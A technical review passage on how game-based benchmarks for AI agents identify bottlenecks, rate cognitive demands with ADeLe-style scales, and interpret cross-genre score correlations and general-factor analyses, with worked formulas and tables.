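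An experiment can identify a game's bottleneck by changing one condition and leaving the rest of the game alone. Aggarwal and Welleck ran the same games at different speeds. GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of them at normal speed, 57.0% when the game ran 64 times slower, and 75.0% when the game paused for each decision. Most of its failures were therefore due to lack of speed, and the 25% of games it failed even with a pause must be hard for some other reason. GameVerse's comparisons of clocks and controls use the same approach, so they are better evidence about bottlenecks than its five categories are.

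Experiments can also replace judgement in sorting games. Zhao and colleagues introduced AFK-Bench, a collection of 120 browser games, along with AutoPILOT. A script assigns each game to one of three types by stopping all input for 60 seconds. If the idle player loses health, a life or the attempt, the game is hostile. If the scene keeps changing but does no harm, the game is benign, and if nothing happens, it is turn-based. Anyone can repeat this test, and no rater has to decide what a game is mainly about.

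The results support the grouping. With the clock paused, GPT-6.1 Sol in VISTA won 56.7% of attempts at hostile games, 55.8% at benign games and 55.8% at turn-based games. In real time, it won only 16.7% of attempts at hostile games. So for this agent, the hostile games were no harder than the others until they ran in real time. Some other agents' scores varied more across the three types with the clock paused, so the types may also differ in other ways that affect those agents.

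The bottleneck changed again when the researchers switched the harness but kept the model. AutoPILOT lets the model write a short program that reads the screen and keeps playing without waiting for the model's next decision. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol won 62.5% of its real-time attempts at hostile games. On GameWorld, the model's success rate in VISTA fell from 84.1% to 42.9% when the games ran in real time, but in AutoPILOT it still reached 80.0% in real time. Reaction speed was a severe bottleneck for one agent and a minor one for the other, although both used the same model on the same games. A bottleneck therefore depends on both the game and the agent, and a label for the game alone can only predict where a typical agent will struggle.

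Such experiments work only for abilities that an experimenter can make unnecessary without changing the game. Pausing the clock removes the need for speed, and semantic control removes the need for precise clicking. It is much harder to remove the need for planning from Civilization VI, or the need to understand witnesses from a detective story, without changing the task. For those abilities, designers mostly have to rely on ratings.

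## Rating individual tasks on scales of demand

FlashAdventure rates whole genres, but a designer can also rate every task separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this for test questions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. The questions are all text and have checkable answers, which makes them much easier to rate than a game. Ying and colleagues later adapted the approach to games in AI GameStore.

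### How a question gets its ratings

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

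Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5, which also covers anything harder. A rubric describes each level and gives three example tasks for it. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scales with the Sally-Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

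Each level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level 3 if a random group needs about 1,000 people for a 95% chance that at least one can answer it. Each further level multiplies the group size by ten. These group sizes were guides for writing the rubrics, not measurements. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) have since tried to calibrate the levels against the world's population. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses some of their data in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* but considers the extrapolation to all of humanity too fragile for now.

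GPT-4o did the rating. For each question and scale, it received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. They discussed every case in which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

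r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings).

Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before their discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the ratings the humans settled on. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good agreement.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because two raters who differ by exactly one level on every question would still get about 0.83 on a six-level scale. The check makes large errors unlikely, but many of GPT-4o's ratings could be one level off, and each level is meant to represent a tenfold difference in how many people you would have to ask to find one who can answer. It is also unclear whether people outside the project would read the rubrics the same way.

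### From success curves to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues first discard questions that rate higher on any other scale, so a question with a 4 for logic and a 5 for mathematical knowledge does not count towards logic. They then calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve passes 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 fails about half of the questions at level 4. The model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its ability profile.

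Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answered 62% of the 3,785 remaining natural science questions and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

Measured abilities still depend on which demands occur together. *Tracking AI progress* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences, which faces a question with demands of 4 and 3 respectively. The model will probably fail because its natural science ability is too low, but the failure lowers its formal science score, and the filter removes the question from the natural science curve.

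Correlated scales make this worse. Most of the correlations in ADeLe are low or moderate, but the scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlates above 0.8 with two others. If questions that are hard on one scale are nearly always hard on another, a model that lacks either ability will look weak on both. Adding tasks that are hard on one scale and easy on the other would fix this, as it would for the overlapping ratings in FlashAdventure.

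The scales also need harder questions. In *Tracking AI progress*, which covers 21 models, at least one model has passed level 5 in every group of scales. ADeLe has no questions rated above 5, so the highest scores are extrapolations.

### Two escape rooms and one agent

An invented example shows how a profile leads to predictions. In a room escape called the Study, all the clues are in view, but the player has to crack a fairly difficult code. In the Lighthouse, the puzzles are easy, but a lamp flashes the code for the last door at the start, and the player needs it much later. The chance of meeting each demand is

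chance = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability)),

which gives 50% when ability equals demand, 73% when it is one level higher and 88% when it is two levels higher.

| | Visual search | Memory | Logical reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's ability | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Study: demand | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Study: chance | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Lighthouse: demand | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lighthouse: chance | 95% | 12% | 98% | 95% |

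If the outcome depends only on the demand the agent finds hardest, the agent escapes from the Study 88% of the time and from the Lighthouse 12% of the time. Each game's ratings add up to 8, so someone who rated only overall difficulty might well rate the two games as equal. Using one set of ratings for all room escapes would also treat them as the same.

The prediction depends heavily on how one combines the four chances:

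| Rule | Study | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest demand alone | 88% | 12% |
| Product of the chances | 60% | 11% |
| Geometric mean | 88% | 57% |
| Ordinary mean | 88% | 75% |

The product treats each demand as a separate requirement, while the means let strong abilities make up for weak ones. That is sometimes reasonable, for example when an agent that forgot a code can work it out again, but in the Lighthouse an agent that failed to notice the lamp can't make up for it with logic.

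Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of mean on ADeLe, using all 18 chances plus the chance of guessing correctly. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that a question the model answered correctly gets a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5. The geometric and ordinary means both scored 0.74, and a mean between the two scored 0.76. They conclude that a large shortfall on one or a few demands matters most, but that considering only the worst one loses information. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and they report no results for the product or for the hardest demand alone.

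Adding a scale that doesn't matter to a task can also raise the mean. If the example had a fifth scale, on which the Lighthouse demands nothing and the agent has an ability of 5, the geometric mean would rise from 57% to 64%, although neither the game nor the agent would have changed. With 18 scales, most of which matter little to a given question, this could distort the predictions a good deal. The predicted chances in ADeLe differed from the actual success rates by 11 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on which mean was used.

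### Predicting results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues used a different method for the paper's main predictions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. Each forest learned from its model's earlier results how to combine the demands. They compared the forests with two classifiers that use the question's text. One uses averaged word embeddings, or numerical representations of words, and the other is a small Llama model trained for the purpose. The table shows the average AUROC across the language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

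| Information used | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text (trained Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text (word embeddings) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Predictions based on the ratings were no better than the trained Llama's on known tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar tasks matter more to a benchmark designer, who wants to know how an agent will do on a game it has never played. The predicted chances of success were off by an average of about 4 percentage points, even on new benchmarks.

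The decline was steepest for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of questions hard enough to make such models fail. GPT-4o was the most predictable model, at 0.88 on known tasks, perhaps because it had rated the questions itself. But Llama-3.1-405B reached 0.87, so any advantage from rating the questions was probably small.

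The last two rows of the table make the 18 scales look less necessary. Six ratings predicted results on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19. Predictions based only on unusualness, length and ease of guessing scored 0.74 on known tasks, although none of these describes a particular ability. Good predictions are therefore only weak evidence that each scale measures something different.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. In a 2026 blog post, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities that designers say their benchmarks measure with the abilities measured according to the ratings. Across 14 benchmarks, the overlap was at most 40%, and for nine it was zero. The overlap is low partly because the standard is strict, since a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it covers a good range of levels on that ability's scale. Even so, designers' descriptions of their benchmarks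 seem to be a poor guide to what the tasks demand.

### AI GameStore

Ying and colleagues found their games in the top 100 of five App Store categories in 15 countries and among 500 independent games on Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which were suitable for conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a new version of each game from a description, and a researcher played it and asked for fixes. This took about half an hour per game.

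Rebuilding a game could easily change its cognitive demands, so 25 people played the ten public games and compared them with clips of the originals. They rated the similarity of the demands at 81 out of 100, compared with 30 for clips of unrelated games.

The rubrics resemble those in ADeLe but suit games better. A game in which the player matches pairs of cards has a memory demand of 2. Finding the way through a maze with only the immediate surroundings visible is a 3, and using information from hours earlier is a 5. Three of the paper's authors did the annotation. Their agreement before discussion was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but only 0.56 for the ability they rated least consistently.

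Seven models and 106 people played the games for two minutes each. The games paused every second so that the models could choose their next moves. All seven models averaged less than 10% of the median human score, but they are well behind the best models of late 2026. The following breakdown covers 98 of the games, grouped by the ability rated highest for each game.

| Highest-rated ability | Games | Models' average score (human median = 100) |
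|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Several equally high | 29 | 4.7 |
| Learning how the game works | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

A second breakdown counts a game under every ability it demands enough of. In this breakdown, the models did worst on memory, planning and learning how the game works, which Ying and colleagues call the most significant bottlenecks. The evidence for memory is thin, since the average memory rating across the 100 games is 0.2 out of 5 and memory is not the single highest demand in any of them. A model that fails one of the few games counted under memory may be failing because of something else the game requires. A regression on all seven ratings could in principle separate the effects of these demands, but Ying and colleagues found that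 100 games were too few for a robust result. Only two of the seven abilities have plenty of games that demand them, and designers can use the ratings to see which games to add.

Ying and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on six of the abilities with their rankings on established tests of similar abilities. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. However, the models' overall ranking correlated at 0.94 with a general index of AI performance. If some models are better at nearly everything, all six correlations would be high even if the ratings failed to distinguish the abilities.

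The games also provide some evidence on whether success depends on the hardest single demand or on the combination of demands. The models came close to human scores mostly in games that relied heavily on just one ability, and their scores fell sharply as the number of abilities rose. This suggests that the combination matters, but a game with many demands is also more likely to include one that the models are especially bad at.

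An experiment that raises a single demand would be a better test, and Ying and colleagues have the means to run one. They asked two players to propose new versions of 30 games, which a language model then built. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while avoiding a cat that patrols a platform. In the new version, the cat can go anywhere but only notices what is in its line of sight, so the player has to think about what the cat can see. The researchers did not test the models on these versions.

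### Long games and agents with tools

Each question in ADeLe has one set of ratings, but the demands of an adventure game change during play. A player may spend ten minutes searching drawers, then need to remember something from the first room. If the designer rates the hardest moment, the ratings don't show how often such moments occur. If the designer averages over the game, a single moment that stops most agents barely affects the ratings. Rating each milestone separately would avoid both problems but require many more ratings.

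Even then, the chance of finishing depends on the number of milestones. In Crimson Room, an agent with a 95% chance of reaching each milestone from the previous one would complete all 14 only 49% of the time. ADeLe's volume scale partly accounts for this. Zhou and colleagues point out that ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, although they demand no more quantitative reasoning. But unlike someone giving a written answer, a game player can often recover from a mistake. AI GameStore mostly avoids the issue by using two-minute episodes, and Ying and colleagues leave adapting ADeLe to sequences of decisions for future work.

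Notes and tools can also change the demands a task places on an agent. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies demand ratings to jobs and warns that its profiles describe models in isolation, while companies increasingly use models with external memory, planning modules and tools. If the agent in the invented example can write down the code the lamp flashes, the Lighthouse's memory demand might fall from 4 to 1. The agent's chance of escaping would then rise from 12% to 73% under the hardest-demand rule. An ability profile for a GUI agent should therefore come from tests of the whole agent, including its notes and tools.

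*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) comes closer to this. It tests complete agents that answer questions about data and breaks the results down by 19 levels of demand. In one experiment, orchestration, in which several agents divide the work, made the agents classed as "investigators" less accurate on 18 of the 19 levels and those classed as "premature answerers" more accurate on all 19. Whether orchestration helped depended mainly on the agent, though the demands of the task influenced how much it helped or hurt.

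## Whether agents' scores show that genres differ

Agents' scores are a separate check on the demand ratings. If two genres require different abilities, and agents differ in how much of each ability they have, some agents should do well in one genre and badly in the other. If agents rank in the same order in both genres, the scores are no reason to treat the genres as different tests.

A gap between average scores isn't enough. All agents may make less progress in one genre simply because the designers set harder targets there, so what matters is whether the order of the agents changes. The usual measure of this is the correlation across agents. If x is an agent's score in one genre and y its score in the other,

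r = sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √(sum of (x − mean x)² × sum of (y − mean y)²).

The correlation is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling straight line. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the agents' ranks.

### Correlations in GameWorld

Ouyang and colleagues published progress scores by genre for 18 agents in GameWorld. The agents use 13 models, five of which appear twice, once with mouse and keyboard and once with named actions. These are the correlations between the genres' progress scores:

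| | Platformer | Puzzle | Runner | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Platformer | | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Puzzle | | | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Runner | | | | 0.63 |

Nine of the ten correlations between genres are positive, so agents that are good at one genre tend to be good at the others. The correlation is highest between puzzle and simulation games, although Minesweeper and running a shop in Monkey Mart have little in common on the surface. It is much lower between puzzle and runner games, as one would expect if puzzles test planning and runners test reactions.

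The low correlation between runner and puzzle scores, 0.20, is weak evidence that the genres differ, however. Runner scores range only from 49.0% to 55.6%, and every agent completed between 10 and 13 of the 40 runner tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of four agents, overall progress had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 points. With 40 tasks instead of 170, a genre score should vary about twice as much, or by 1 to 2.3 points, if the noise is similar for all tasks. The runner scores of the 18 agents have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the differences between them could easily be noise. Such noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlation may be considerably stronger.

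Runner scores correlate at 0.63 with simulation scores, so they can't be pure noise. But the correlation falls to 0.30 without the three agents with the highest runner scores.

The table also includes two versions of some models, so it has fewer independent agents than it lists. Averaging the two versions of each repeated model leaves 13 models and hardly changes the correlations, which are 0.72 between puzzle and simulation scores and 0.21 between puzzle and runner scores. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.3 to 0.9 for the first correlation and about −0.4 to 0.7 for the second. They overlap so much that the two correlations may not differ at all.

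The only negative correlation, −0.05 between arcade and platformer games, depends on one agent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small GUI agent from ByteDance, made the most arcade progress (31.4%) of the eight agents that control the mouse and keyboard directly, but the least platformer progress (24.4%) of all 18 agents. Without this agent, the correlation rises to 0.29.

The differences between UI-TARS's genre scores are partly real. It leads the next agent on arcade games by only 0.3 points and completed just two of the 35 arcade tasks, so its first place there means little. Its platformer score is stronger evidence of a real difference, because it is at least 6.9 points below that of every other agent with direct control. Qwen3-VL-235B, which also has direct control, made almost the same overall progress (31.4%, against 31.1% for UI-TARS) but scored 8 points lower on arcade games and 11 points higher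 on platformers. Their overall scores would therefore not help someone choose between them for a platformer.

### Weaknesses that all agents share

Correlations cannot reveal an ability that every agent lacks, because a shared weakness doesn't change their ranking. Comparing agents with people can help. Ouyang and colleagues had two postgraduate computer science students play the same tasks as the agents, with the same limit of 100 actions per task. The novice had never seen the games, while the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls.

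| Genre | Average of 18 agents | Best agent | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 26.4% | 33.5% | 55.5% | 73.9% |
| Platformer | 35.0% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 88.0% |
| Puzzle | 40.7% | 56.2% | 63.1% | 77.1% |
| Runner | 51.7% | 55.6% | 72.0% | 87.8% |
| Simulation | 10.9% | 21.1% | 62.0% | 86.0% |

The average agent made 72% as much progress as the novice in runner games but only 18% as much in simulations. The two people didn't struggle with the simulations, as they should have if those tasks were simply harder. The simulations seem to require something that all these agents were bad at, such as keeping several goals in mind, even though simulation scores correlate fairly well with puzzle scores. This evidence is only suggestive because there was just one person at each level of experience, and another novice might be very bad at Wordle or unusually good at Pac-Man.

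### Comparing games with other benchmarks

Correlations between genres show whether models that do well in one genre also do well in another, but not which abilities the genres share. To identify those abilities, *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares games with benchmarks on clearer subjects, such as mathematics or programming. Its six games include Tetris, Ace Attorney and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. The researchers collected eight models' results on 20 other benchmarks and computed their rank correlations with the game scores. Sokoban correlated strongly with mathematics and coding, and Ace Attorney with a language test. The main analysis leaves out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much between runs.

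They then looked for latent abilities, meaning abilities that nobody measured directly but that could explain the pattern of scores. Their method, low-rank matrix factorisation, approximates the large table of models and benchmarks with two smaller ones. The first describes each model by a few numbers, and the second gives the weight of each of those numbers in each benchmark. The researchers used four numbers and interpreted them by the benchmarks with the largest weights:

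| Latent ability | Games that rely on it most |
|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | Ace Attorney |
| Coding | Candy Crush |
| Symbolic and puzzle-solving skill | Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush |
| Physical reasoning | Sokoban |

They conclude that games test combinations of abilities, not isolated ones. This is plausible and agrees with the demand ratings in AI GameStore, but it is uncertain which abilities the games test. As the researchers point out, many factorisations fit the same table equally well, and the resulting numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as an ability. Four numbers per model is also a lot for only eight models.

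Another of their analyses shows how unstable such results can be. They predicted each model's rank in a game from its performance in five categories of benchmark. When the categories were language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding, the predicted rank in Tetris depended mainly on coding and mathematics. When they replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles, nearly all the weight moved to puzzles and almost none remained on mathematics. The same change raised the correlation for the 2048 predictions from 0.25 to 0.73. A formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight data points in many ways, so the weights are weak evidence of what Tetris requires.

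A training experiment in the same paper is more informative. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified Sokoban puzzles and tested it on other tasks. Its success rate rose from 9.0% to 17.6% on simplified Tetris, from 9.0% to 29.5% on rearranging stacks of blocks, and even from 7.0% to 19.1% in a simulated online shop. But its score stayed at about 89% on school mathematics and fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on writing database queries.

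Across models, Sokoban scores correlate with mathematics and coding scores, yet training on Sokoban improved neither. The mathematics score was already high, which left little room to improve, but this can't explain why the database score didn't improve. One explanation is that developers work on planning, mathematics and code at the same time, so newer models are better at all three even if the skills are largely separate. Correlated scores therefore don't prove that two tasks need the same ability.

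### The case for one general score

The positive correlations in GameWorld are part of a much older pattern. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, treats each score as a mixture:

score on a test = loading × general factor + remainder.

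The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. With standardised scores and a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If the actual correlations don't fit this pattern, the analyst adds more factors. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance. The main difference, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, is that factor analysis separates what tests share from what is specific to each test, whereas a principal component mixes the two.

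Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human tests. The share is often higher for AI models. Krakauer found 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found 82% for 83 models across six domains of creative work, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in its data. For the five genres in GameWorld, the first component accounts for 54% of the variance. It would account for 20% if the genres were uncorrelated.

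These results make a strong case for a single score. When scores correlate, an average cancels out much of the noise and the peculiarities of individual tests. The expected correlation between the average of k tests and the average of another k tests of the same kind is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between tests. In Zhu's data r is 0.79 for twelve benchmarks, which gives 0.98. A second team could choose twelve comparable benchmarks and would rank the models almost identically. In GameWorld, r is about 0.40 for five genres, which gives 0.77. That is lower but still respectable, given how noisy the individual genre scores are.

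A single score can also predict results on a benchmark that didn't contribute to it. Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its results from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, the plain average explained 77% of the variance, and a model with three factors explained 81%. But the extra factors made predictions worse with two of the four statistical methods Zhu tried. An average is therefore a good way to judge which of many models is generally better when there is no particular task in mind.

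A benchmark's subject also has only a modest effect on how models rank. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the same pattern held for game genres, agents' rankings would differ only slightly more between genres than within them.

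### Why the factor may be weaker than it looks

Part of the general factor reflects the choice of models. A model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years produces high correlations whatever the tests measure. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In a factor analysis of Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range includes no change. The general factor seems to survive this adjustment, but it matters less for comparing models released at about the same time, as buyers usually do.

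Krakauer also argues that the factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group has four models, far too few to establish a trend.

The number of factors found depends partly on the analyst's choices. Zhu kept only factors larger than those found in random data of the same size, which left one. A similar comparison in *Cost-Efficient Estimation* allowed up to three, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* arrived at eight. A small sample also makes further factors hard to detect by comparison with random data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor but still finds leftover correlations between tests with related content, so finding one factor doesn't mean that everything else is noise.

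The variation in scores that general capability doesn't explain may be especially important for GUI agents. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, general capability, accounts for only about half of the variance. BALROG, a benchmark made of games, has nearly as much weight in it as the leading science and coding tests. The second component, "Claudiness", separates models that are good at agent tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is named after the older Claude models, which scored highest on it. The desktop-use benchmarks OSWorld and OSUniverse have some of the largest weights in this component and aren't among the main contributors to the first. The second component is only borderline significant and many of the scores are estimates for missing data, but it suggests that skill at operating a computer is partly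 separate from general capability.

Epoch AI suggests that the general factor may reflect one underlying ability that improves everything, or many separate abilities that developers pay to improve at the same time. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The difference matters when an agent meets an unfamiliar kind of game, because its general ability can be expected to help only in the first case.

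### Which tasks a model completes

Even a perfect ranking of models would not show how much progress they can make in each genre. Puzzle and simulation scores in GameWorld correlate at 0.74, but the agents average 40.7% progress on one and 10.9% on the other. Estimating how hard each genre is can correct for this. Epoch AI does this for benchmarks by fitting a curve that converts a model's overall index into an expected score on each benchmark.

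In Zhu's test, scores predicted from the average that explained 77% of the variance were still typically off by nearly half a standard deviation. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but often not to tell apart two neighbours on a leaderboard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single scale, acknowledges that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images.

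The expected score also doesn't show which tasks an agent completed. OpenAI's and Google's computer-use agents each completed 28 of GameWorld's 170 tasks, a success rate of 16.5%. OpenAI's agent completed seven puzzle tasks and Google's completed four, but Google's completed one more task than OpenAI's in each of the platformer, runner and simulation genres. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but even if the agents had completed the same number of tasks in every genre, they might have completed different ones.

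The overall ranking in GameWorld also depends far more on puzzle games than on runner games. Puzzle progress correlates at 0.93 with overall progress, while runner progress correlates at only 0.45, although there are more runner tasks. The puzzle correlation is high partly because puzzle scores are included in the total, but more because they vary by 30 points between agents, while runner scores vary by less than 7. A genre in which all agents score about the same has almost no effect on the ranking, even if it contains many games.

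*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found both a general factor across 156 models and very specific failures. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain any. People who could see their earlier moves did almost perfectly, but several models with the same record scored near zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information about the game. The image-only score is the relevant one for an agent that has to work from the screen, and a high general score would not have predicted it.

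## Human play as evidence of variation within a genre

Correlations between genres treat each genre as a single test, so they cannot show whether the games within a genre are alike. Agents' scores on FlashAdventure help little, because the agents mostly fail. COAST, the best of them, made no progress in 17 of the 26 mysteries and room escapes. Ahn and colleagues instead base their claim about variation within a genre on human play. In *FlashAdventure*, they report how many steps three players, A, B and C, needed to finish the same ten mysteries and ten room escapes. Each person played each game once.

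| Game | A | B | C | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mysteries* | | | | |
| Sherlock Holmes: The Tea Shop Murder Mystery | 718 | 439 | 752 | B |
| Sherlock Holmes 2 | 399 | 1,037 | 823 | A |
| Vortex Point 1 | 707 | 1,461 | 794 | A |
| Vortex Point 2 | 1,147 | 595 | 646 | B |
| Vortex Point 3 | 466 | 588 | 503 | A |
| Pierre Hotel | 862 | 318 | 1,013 | B |
| Small Town Detective | 437 | 1,103 | 905 | A |
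| Dakota Winchester's Adventures | 326 | 568 | 502 | A |
| Saucy Devil Gordon | 297 | 387 | 455 | A |
| Nick Bounty: A Case of the Crabs | 1,292 | 1,660 | 531 | C |
| *Room escapes* | | | | |
| Computer Office Escape | 1,625 | 747 | 741 | C |
| Camping Room Escape | 1,430 | 2,376 | 1,141 | C |
| Space Museum Escape | 1,283 | 1,119 | 1,936 | B |
| Wood Workshop Escape | 848 | 1,452 | 947 | A |
| Geometric Room Escape | 1,247 | 2,221 | 1,099 | C |
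| Game Cafe Escape | 1,280 | 1,091 | 1,262 | B |
| Machine Room Escape | 896 | 903 | 1,206 | A |
| VideoStudio Escape | 1,513 | 2,341 | 2,330 | A |
| Design House Escape | 1,671 | 1,402 | 1,482 | B |
| Elevator Room Escape | 1,227 | 1,194 | 2,362 | B |

The fastest player varies from game to game, even within a series. Player A finished the first Vortex Point game in 754 fewer steps than player B, but needed 552 more steps than B in the second. Ahn and colleagues take this as evidence that even similar games differ in structure.

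### How little the rankings agree

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. It is 1 if the players finish in the same order in every game and 0 if the games favour no player over another. To calculate it, one ranks the players in each game and adds up each player's ranks. Then

W = 12 × S / (m² × (k³ − k)),

where m is the number of games, k is the number of players, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the players' rank totals and the average total. With ten games and three players, perfect agreement gives totals of 10, 20 and 30.

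In the mysteries, the totals are 15 for A, 23 for B and 22 for C, so S is 38 and W is 0.19. Random orderings would agree at least this well more than 15% of the time, so A's lead may be due to chance. In the room escapes, all three totals are 20, so W is 0. Random orderings produce an exact tie only about 3% of the time, so this one is partly a coincidence and is no stronger evidence than a W slightly above 0 would be.

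The step counts show the same pattern. After subtracting each game's average, consistent differences between the players explain about 6% of the remaining variation in the mysteries and 5% in the room escapes. Three equally good players would be expected to produce about 10%, because their averages would still differ by chance. (Ten games with three players contain 20 independent differences within games, and the differences between the players' averages account for two of them.) The shares fall to 5% and 2% when using the logarithm of the step counts, which corrects for the fact that a difference of 200 steps means more in a short game than in a long one.

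On average, A needed the fewest steps in both genres and B the most. This is only a faint sign of general skill, because with three players the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

Ahn and colleagues add that performance varied even more in the room escapes than in the mysteries, which is true in absolute steps. But the room escapes took about twice as long, and the mysteries varied more relative to their average step count. The typical spread between players was about 44% of the average in the mysteries and 32% in the room escapes.

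The published table also contains some errors. It gives the standard deviation of C's room-escape scores as 964, but the step counts give about 405. B's should be about 417, not 361. The table also names C as the best player in Design House Escape, although B needed fewer steps. These errors don't affect the argument, except that the 964 figure wrongly makes C look far more erratic than the other two players.

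A bigger problem is that the paper does not appear to explain where some of the room-escape counts come from. The three players' average matches the one in the paper's main human study for nine of the ten mysteries but for none of the room escapes. For example, all three people who played Machine Room Escape in the main study finished within 1,000 steps, but C needed 1,206, so at least some of the room-escape counts must come from other plays.

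### Skill, fit and luck

The step counts support the cautious claim that being fastest in one game does not guarantee being fastest in the next. It is much less clear that they show differences in structure between the games. One can think of each count as a sum:

steps = game's average + player's general skill + player-by-game interaction + luck.

The player-by-game interaction is the part of a score specific to a particular player on a particular game. Someone with a good eye for colour patterns, for example, might do unusually well in an escape room full of them. Luck is whatever would change if the same person could play the same game for the first time again, such as which drawer they opened first. If the games in a genre demand different abilities, the interaction should be large. But with one play per person per game, no calculation can separate the interaction from luck.

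Suppose that ten rooms each have a key hidden in one of 50 drawers, and three equally careful players open the drawers in random order. The task is exactly the same in every room, but the fastest player will still change from room to room, W will be close to zero, and the results will look much like the table above.

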